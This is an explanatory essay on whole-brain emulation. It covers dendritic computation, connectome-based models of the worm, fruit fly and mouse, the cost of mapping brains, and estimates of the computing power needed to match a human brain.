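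NMDA receptors matter because of a magnesium ion that blocks them at low voltage. At a typical magnesium concentration, the unblocked fraction is roughly

1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(−0.062V))

with V in millivolts. This is about 4% at −70 mV and 36% at −30 mV. A few inputs close together on a dendrite can therefore raise the local voltage, unblock more receptors and let in more current than the same inputs would if they arrived far apart. An ordinary artificial unit just adds its inputs, so it can't capture this.

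The artificial network in this experiment imitated a simulated neuron, not a living one, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) makes clear. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a brain equals 86 billion deep networks. Beniaguev and colleagues used a network with no memory of its own, which has to recompute the cell's current state each time from a window of past input. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) instead gave a single artificial unit several internal memories that fade at different rates. This unit matched the same kind of detailed model with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier approach had needed millions.

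Reproducing everything a cell does is harder than reproducing what is useful about it. A network that had to predict the exact voltages in a pocket calculator would also need many parameters, most of which would have nothing to do with arithmetic. The 2021 result shows that a cortical neuron can compute more than an ordinary artificial unit, but not that the brain depends on all that extra capacity, or that an engineer couldn't get the same result with more of the ordinary units.

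Simple neurons do better in comparisons of whole circuits. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute built two versions of a model of about 230,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex. The wiring was identical, but one version used neurons with realistic shapes and the other represented each neuron as a single point. After tuning, the two versions matched recorded distributions of firing rates about equally well. Christian Rössert and colleagues at Blue Brain had already reduced the 2015 rat circuit to point neurons, and its activity agreed well with that of the detailed version. A model of the fly's brain that used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and wiring from a real fly has also predicted some behaviour.

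These results are good evidence that modellers can often ignore a neuron's shape when predicting average activity, at least near the conditions for which they tuned the simple neurons. They are weaker evidence about learning. Wright and colleagues found that synapses on a mouse neuron's basal and apical dendrites strengthen under different conditions. A neuron modelled as a single point has no separate dendrites, but a modeller could give its synapses two labels and two learning rules, which would take far less computation than simulating every branch. Researchers still had to study real dendrites to learn that two rules were needed.

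Even a detailed cell model may leave out important features of real neurons. The Fugaku simulation uses what the website of its simulator, Neulite, calls a perisomatic model. In such models, the voltage-sensitive channels are at the cell body, and the dendrites only conduct signals passively. A simulated neuron can therefore have hundreds of compartments and still lack some of the active mechanisms of real dendrites.

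The physicist Richard Jones thinks all these models are too coarse. In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (Soft Machines), he compares a brain with the processor in a phone. An engineer can predict what the processor will do without knowing where its atoms are, because its designers made the circuits switch cleanly between 0 and 1 despite small physical differences. Nobody designed brains that way, and when a brain learns, the signals physically alter the synapses that carry them, through proteins that change shape. A single protein can act as a logic gate, and cells processed information with molecules long before there were neurons. Jones concludes that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, and that a true simulation would have to work at that scale, far beyond the reach of any foreseeable computer.

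The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would apply to bones, lungs and blood, which people have replaced or modelled without tracking each molecule. Evolution also produces modular parts. A system that processes signals has to keep them separate from most of its other physical details, which would otherwise corrupt the signals. Hanson notes that about 200,000 people already had artificial ears.

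Cochlear implants are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because they replace a sensor at the edge of the nervous system and leave the brain to learn what the new signals mean. But Jones's conclusion doesn't follow from the chemistry either. Molecules determine how strong a synapse is and how it changes. If a fairly simple rule describes the change, a program can use the rule and ignore the molecules, just as the Hodgkin-Huxley equation describes the combined effect of many channel proteins without tracking them individually. The underlying question is whether such rules exist for the processes that matter, which biologists will have to settle one process at a time.

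Jones also sets a demanding standard, to predict how one particular person will behave. That requires the right values for that person's synapses, which no one can measure in a living brain. A builder of neuromorphic AI needs only a system that learns and reasons as well as a person, so many more approximations would be acceptable.

Most neuroscientists seem to disagree with Jones about where memories are stored. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, a majority agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not molecular details. But respondents had no clear consensus on the exact scale. The only details most considered too fine to matter were those at the level of atoms within molecules or smaller.

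### Why a running simulation needn't be intelligent

A simulation can solve every equation correctly and still have no abilities. A brain's abilities depend on the strengths its synapses have acquired through evolution, growth and experience. CerebroSim uses random synaptic strengths, and Blue Brain uses typical values for each type of connection. Averages don't preserve what a brain has learned. Averaging the weights of two artificial networks trained separately on the same task usually produces a network that performs far worse than either.

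The simulation could in principle learn these strengths, as an infant does. It would need a correct learning rule, the chemical signals that control learning, a body to act with and years of experience. Researchers would still have to find the brain's learning rules in order to write them into the program. At 32 times slower than real time, each simulated year would take 32 years. The other option is to copy the strengths from a mature brain, which requires a connectome with far more information than the position of each synapse.

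The usual tests wouldn't reveal that anything was missing, because firing rates, rhythms and the size of synaptic responses are similar in animals that know very different things. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes an early model of the whole human cortex by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which had simplified neurons and synapses that could change. The model was extremely sensitive to its starting state. It produced several of the rhythms found in human brains but had no human abilities, so these rhythms are weak evidence that a model thinks like a brain.

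A simulation that behaved intelligently might still explain very little. Jonas and Kording met a similar problem when they analysed a working microprocessor. A simulated brain would still at least make experiments easier, because researchers could record from every cell, change one thing and rerun the simulation from the same state.

Detailed models are most useful for questions about physical processes that they already represent. For example, an electrode in the brain picks up spikes from many cells, and researchers use software to infer which cell produced each spike. In a simulation, they can check these inferences against the true source of every spike, which is unknown in living tissue. Researchers have used the rat cortex model of Isbister and colleagues to measure how these inferences distort estimates of brain activity, and to work out which cells contribute to the electrical signals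 recorded from the scalp.

Such work doesn't always need a large model. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* uses a model of 6,410 neurons to study electrical stimulation of the touch cortex. The stimulation patterns match those used in earlier tests of what animals could tell apart. The shape of the cells matters here because current from an electrode can start a spike partway along an output fibre, and the spike then travels back to the cell body. A point neuron can't reproduce this because it has no fibre.

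## From wiring diagrams to running models of worms, flies and mice

Most of the large simulations in the last section used random or average connections. Modellers can instead use a real animal's connections if they have its connectome, a map of the neurons in its nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have complete connectomes for a worm and the fruit fly, and several groups have run them inside simulated bodies. These models are the best evidence so far on how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring, although lifelike movement is a poor sign that a model is accurate.

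### From tissue to a running model

Mapping starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically, stain with heavy metals and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, and software lines up the images and follows every neuron from one slice to the next. The software sometimes splits a neuron into fragments, which loses connections, or merges two neurons, which creates false connections. People then correct these errors, a job called proofreading. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) puts proofreading at 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain.

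Other programs find the synapses and use their appearance to predict which chemical messenger each neuron releases. The messenger usually determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The result is a large table in which each entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, positive if j excites and negative if it inhibits. A running model needs much more than this table.

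| What a model needs | What the map provides | How modellers usually fill the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which neurons connect | Nearly all of it, apart from tracing errors | Proofreading |
| How strong each connection is | The number of synapses and roughly their size | Multiply the number by a constant, or fit it |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | Indirect clues in the images | Predict the messenger |
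| Each neuron's threshold and speed | Almost nothing | Use the same values for all, or fit them |
| Electrical connections | Often missing | Leave them out, or add a few by hand |
| Chemicals that act beyond the synapse | Almost nothing | Leave them out |
| How synapses change with experience | A single moment | Keep them fixed, or add a rule from experiments |

The last stage is to attach a body. Events in a virtual world set the firing of the model's sensory neurons, the network runs for a few milliseconds, and the firing of some output neurons moves the body, which changes what it senses. Someone has to decide how to convert a smell into a firing rate and a firing rate into a step, because a connectome of the brain doesn't specify either. Much of the argument about the 2026 models concerns these two decisions.

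### The worm, forty years on

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues pieced together its wiring from five animals and published it in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, far too little for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. Their map has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Biologists have since made about ten maps from individual worms, but nobody has built a full emulation of the worm.

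Critics of brain emulation often bring this up. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, replies that modellers lack the recordings of the worm's activity they need to set the strengths, and that the worm is hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely.

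That is a fair reply, but better recordings have also revealed a problem with the wiring diagram itself. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

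Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with signs estimated from the genes each neuron uses. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more. Over all pairs, though, the fit was so poor that R² was below zero, meaning that predicting the average response for every pair would have done better. The researchers next used a program to find the best sign and strength for every connection on the map, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

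Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms that can't release most of these chemicals, signals followed the wiring somewhat more closely. The chemicals can also reverse a connection's effect. One of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons has the machinery to inhibit its partner, but excites it because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like messenger. The worms tested were immobile and unusually sluggish, so the atlas isn't a perfect record of normal signalling. But it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, so measurement errors can't fully explain why signals depart from the wiring.

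Worm models have still improved. In OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, the simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received none back. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from Beijing, sends signals in both directions and crawls towards a target in a realistic zigzag. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a small set of neurons that control forward and backward movement, and compares simulated stimulation of each one with Randi's measurements. Quilee Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and trained ordinary artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. None of these models comes close to simulating a worm that also learns, sleeps and looks for a mate.

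### What the fly's wiring predicts

Simple models built from the fruit fly's wiring have done better than those built from the worm's, even though the fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, hundreds of times more than the worm's whole body. Fly neurons mostly spike, whereas most of the worm's neurons are thought to send graded signals, so standard spiking models suit the fly better. Biologists can also switch single types of fly neuron on and off, which makes the models' predictions easy to check.

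In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled every neuron as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with constants from earlier work on flies. They set the strength of each connection directly from its synapse count, at 0.275 millivolts per synapse, the only constant they adjusted. With these values, a single spike makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so most neurons need several inputs within a few milliseconds to fire.

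The researchers then made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. At a moderate rate of stimulation, the motor neuron fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They also tested 106 types of neuron in living flies by switching them on with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed 4 other types that also did. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, and always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 87% of them. Excluding these 106 tests, 84% of the model's predictions were right.

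Stronger evidence for the model is that it corrected a mistake. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong enough, and experiments confirmed both parts. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Counting synapses would not have predicted the difference, since the second group apparently also excites cells that inhibit the grooming neuron.

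The model's failures match information missing from the wiring diagram. All its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. In real flies, one such neuron triggers feeding, probably by silencing a cell that was holding the response back, and the model got this wrong. It also got wrong the effect of a neuron that seems to work by releasing peptides.

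*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring map fixed which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but left 734 numbers unknown, two for each type of neuron and one for each kind of connection between types. The researchers set these by backpropagation, training the network to estimate how things were moving in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

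The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with published experiments. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical answer across the ten versions was right for all 32 neuron types whose preference biologists already knew, and the single best version was right for 30. The models also picked out T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that biologists have identified as the fly's motion detectors.

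To see what the wiring contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 numbers randomly. The network still got most of the light and dark preferences right but did badly on the direction of motion. When they kept the training but gave the model only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted activity poorly. So the wiring explains some properties by itself, but others also require training on the right task.

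Filling the gaps this way requires knowing what a circuit is for, and the same requirement is the weak point of Byrnes's plan for copying the cortex. Success with this approach is also partly a success for the machine-learning route, because the training method came from machine learning.

### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 a video of a virtual fly attracted millions of views. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The American start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to the fly's virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

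Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon, where Shiu now works, combined his brain model with Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Eon reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Two neurons steer, another sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They describe the visual activity as "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

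Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but in making it Eon concedes that the connectome doesn't produce the walking movements. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that supports brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the wiring acts as a switch for ready-made behaviours, and that such a body could also look like a fly if it were fed a random signal. The foundation wants modellers to check whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as a real fly's. Feeding and grooming had already worked in Shiu's model without a body, so the video added very little evidence about the brain.

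In August 2026 Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington gave an extreme example of such an illusion in *The digital sphinx*, which put a model of a worm's nervous system in charge of a simulated fly's body. Signals from the fly's simulated senses went into a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*. The activity of the worm's motor neurons then went into an artificial neural network, which the team trained by reinforcement learning to drive the fly's legs so that the body moved like a real fly's. The simulated fly learned to walk very realistically.

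A worm has no legs, and its last common ancestor with the fly lived more than 500 million years ago. Tuthill and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless" and say we can learn nothing about either animal from it. It works because of the trained network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. The worm's neurons turn the fly's sensory input into changing patterns of activity. As long as different body positions produce different patterns, a flexible enough network can probably learn which movement should come next, so almost any set of connections might work in place of the worm's.

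The assessment published by *eLife* rated the evidence for the basic claim as solid but asked for fuller analyses and a clearer description of the methods. The claim is that a model can behave like an animal without resembling its nervous system, and one working example is enough to show this. The sphinx means that good walking is no evidence for the wiring if a trained network sits between the wiring and the legs, or if the designers train the wiring itself. It doesn't show that every connectome model with a body is uninformative. The caution about trained wiring applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a network that learns to move a simulated body.

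### Flies that play Doom, and a fairer test

More demonstrations followed within weeks. In September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*). It has about 166,700 neurons and, unlike the map that Shiu used, includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can therefore follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

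Programmers soon had the simulated fly playing Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and others tried Minecraft, Bitcoin trading and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly makes little use of what it sees and can play only the one track it learned. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or used backpropagation to change the connectome's own weights.

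One hobbyist's project is more informative, though about hardware rather than flies. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that runs about one and a half times faster than real time on a single gaming graphics card. The simulation receives webcam images and controls a small walking machine. Computing power is evidently no longer the obstacle to an accurate model of a fly.

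Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the kind of test that the sphinx calls for. They modelled the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, with 172,433 neurons, using Shiu's constants and no training. Two fixed rules connected the network to a body. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons set the gait, while a few other neurons controlled turns. Twenty simulated flies with different random inputs and starting conditions searched nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls.

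| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
| --- | --- |
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Same number and signs of connections, partners shuffled | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Measured wiring's leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The mushroom body is the fly's main centre for learning about smells. Disabling it was almost certain to do damage, because the rule for turning uses its output. The shuffled network is a better comparison. Shuffling keeps the general statistics of the wiring and removes only the information about which neurons connect to which, yet most of the ability is lost. Because there is no trained network to make up for bad wiring, this is good evidence that the real connections matter. It doesn't show that they produce walking, since the gait still comes from a rule.

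Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways that biologists understand, using criteria written in advance, and seven passed outright. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. Two steering pathways passed because they raised the signal to the legs on the correct side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

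The model's failures show what scanning missed. A real fly escapes a looming object when a very large neuron, the giant fibre, triggers a jump, partly through an electrical connection. The map lists only 13 chemical synapses at that connection, so in the model the signal stops there. The signal got through once the researchers added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side by hand.

Smell had a different problem. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells, but in the model it activated 68%, and two different odours produced nearly the same pattern. One contributing error was that software had predicted the wrong chemical messenger for a large neuron that normally keeps these cells quiet, so in the model it excited them. The researchers got realistic patterns by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They could then teach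 the model fly to avoid a particular odour by adding a rule that weakens certain synapses when dopamine arrives. The rule came from experiments on living flies, because a connectome doesn't include learning rules.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Most of a fly's wiring is the same from one animal to the next, and it largely determines what each circuit does. Mineault points out that learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex, so the rough rule of multiplying synapse counts by a constant may work less well there.

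The largest attempt to study this is MICrONS, a project funded by an American intelligence research agency. It published its main results in 2025. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex as the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The block measures about a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced the whole block, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

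Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an artificial network on such recordings from several mice to predict each neuron's response from the video and the animal's own behaviour. The network also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as moving dots, and needed relatively little data to adapt to a new mouse. When the team applied it to the MICrONS mouse, the parameters it had learned for each neuron helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the same network to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even across layers and areas.

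These results are useful, but the network is an ordinary deep network that learned to match the cells' output. Researchers used the connectome to check what it had learned, not to build it. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is a simulation, which reproduces what a system does but not necessarily how, rather than an emulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up.

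### The price of a whole mouse brain

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping them all would take up to 17 years. According to Schons, twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

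Proofreading is the largest cost because mouse neurons are so large and branched. A person can check a fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would need 1.4 million person-years. Wellcome's figure works out to $100 to $300 per neuron, while Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000, so Wellcome's estimate already assumed that the work would get much cheaper.

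In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER checks whether the result has the shape of a real neuron and rejects joins that look wrong. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the proofreading bill in Wellcome's estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

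Two other techniques could lower the cost further. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells, which can make it 20 times larger, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which would supply some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. The second technique, from the non-profit E11 Bio, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a colour code, so that software can match fragments even across a gap.

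Schons now thinks a whole mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. For both estimates, he assumes that methods that have worked on small samples will keep working on a volume hundreds of times larger. For a human brain he multiplies by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution needed for a connectome is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

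### Why small brains come first

Even a cheap and perfect map would leave most of the gaps in the table above. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to emulation is a lack of data. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and the nearest attempts reach about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and 50% of the neurons in worms. These recordings last from minutes to hours and usually miss individual spikes. Very few datasets cover both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Recording a brain's activity often isn't enough to work out its settings, as the many different models of the lobster's stomach circuit showed. Experimenters also have to stimulate neurons one at a time, as Randi's team did.

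All of this looks achievable for brains of under a million neurons. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva as it responded to moving scenes, then scanned the same brain, and they expected to finish its connectome in 2026. Schons thinks about $100 million would fund a proper programme of such work, and that an accurate model of a fly or a larval fish could follow in three to eight years. That seems plausible, given how much Shiu's model achieved with a single adjustable number. But people who build these models wrote the survey, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, its online version, discloses that Shiu, a co-author, owns shares in Eon. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

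Microscopes can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, nearly all of them near the surface of the cortex, because light doesn't penetrate much deeper. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells throughout a mammal's brain to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from flies and fish how a neuron's shape and proteins determine its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of mouse and human neurons from scans of dead tissue. We can estimate the cost of the scans reasonably well, but nobody knows whether the inference will work or how many kinds of protein it would need to include. Rules learned from a fly's largely inborn circuits may not hold for a cortex that learns throughout life.

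## How much computing power the brain's work requires

One gaming graphics card can run a simple model of a fly's whole nervous system in real time. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and estimates of the computing power needed to match it range from 10^12 (a 1 followed by 12 zeros) to 10^43 operations a second. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. The estimates differ so much mainly because people disagree about how much of the brain's workings a program would have to reproduce.

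### Counting signals

In 1997 Bostrom used the simplest method, which is to count the signals that pass between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He put the result at about 10^17 operations a second, in effect counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

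The firing rate in Bostrom's estimate needs the most correction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), thinks the average neuron probably fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Those rates would put Bostrom's estimate between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to do. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he treated the retina as a detector of edges and movement. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

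1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time. His figure therefore applies only if programmers already know what each part of the brain does, and nobody knows that for most of the cortex.

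The scaling from retina to brain is also uncertain. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13, but later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. Carlsmith finds that the multiplier could be anywhere from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

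Moravec's account of the retina also leaves out its ability to anticipate motion, adapt to different levels of light and signal when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates that artificial networks trained to predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. He gives these figures little weight because such networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires. Still, his estimate for the retina is at least 10,000 times Moravec's, even though the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system.

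### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task a human brain can do. The minimum may be lower, just as a better-designed bridge might need fewer bricks than an existing one.

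Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The model must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million operations a second per neuron for this, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 for 10^11 neurons. The top of that range would be enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron, provided each is modelled as a single compartment.

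He expects the same amount of computing power to cover learning, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. Other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. The assumption about learning seems weaker than the one about signalling, because it is hard to estimate how much computation a learning rule needs when nobody has identified the rule.

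The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, then scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain. Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex as well as the retina. A small image classifier uses about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 a second at ten pictures a second. If matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex (0.01 to 0.1% of the brain), the whole brain needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Other reasonable guesses give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up".

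The limit method starts from the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, which is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. A computer running on the same power could do at most that many operations a second if it erased one bit per operation, or about 10^19 with today's multiplier circuits. A calculation can in theory erase very few bits, so this isn't a strict ceiling on what the brain's work requires. But several of the experts thought it very unlikely that matching the brain would take more operations a second than the number of bits the brain could erase in that time.

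The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith cites two estimates that he didn't check. Paul Christiano's suggests 10^14 or less, and one from the research group AI Impacts suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to do the brain's work, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Several methods give overlapping ranges, but the overlap supports these figures less than it seems to, because each method depends on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

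If every neuron needed a deep network like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the total could rise to about 10^21 operations a second. Using the later artificial unit with internal memories would lower that estimate. If the unit has 5,000 parameters and updates every millisecond, it needs about 10^7 operations a second, or 10^18 for 10^11 neurons.

### The cost of biological detail

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom got much higher figures in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum physics, and multiplied the number of things to track at each level by the work of updating them. A network of simple spiking neurons needs 10^18 operations a second by their table, although the factors they list actually multiply to 10^19. For a biophysical model,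 they assumed 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22

Tracking a hundred chemicals in each of ten times as many compartments raises this to 10^25, and following every molecule raises it to 10^43.

Even the roadmap's figure for simple spiking neurons is a thousand times Carlsmith's 10^15. Much of the gap arises because Carlsmith counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while the roadmap counts it at every time step, a thousand times a second. A program that skips silent synapses could avoid most of this computation, as neuromorphic chips are designed to do.

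The mouse cortex simulation of 2025 provides a rough check on the roadmap's figure of 10^22 operations a second for a biophysical model of the human brain. The simulation ran up to 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku, which can do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. If it used the whole machine at full speed, running it in real time would take about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. A human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses as the simulation, so scaling up by that factor gives about 5 × 10^22. Programs rarely reach a machine's full speed, so the actual number is probably lower, and the roadmap's figure looks about right for this kind of model.

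In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between models of spiking neurons and models that include the cell's chemistry. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Two participants thought that higher-level models might be enough, while two others suspected that early emulations would have to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

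### Running a brain and raising one

All these figures are rates of computation for a brain that already has its knowledge. Training is measured by the total computation it takes, and in machine learning that is far more than using the trained model once takes. One well-known image classifier needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its developers used about 10^19 to train it.

In a 2020 draft report, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how many operations a person's brain performs during their upbringing. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is 10^24. Cotra gave this estimate, the "lifetime anchor", only 5% of the weight in her forecast, and even then assumed that a computer would need about 1,000 times as many operations as a brain, or 10^27.

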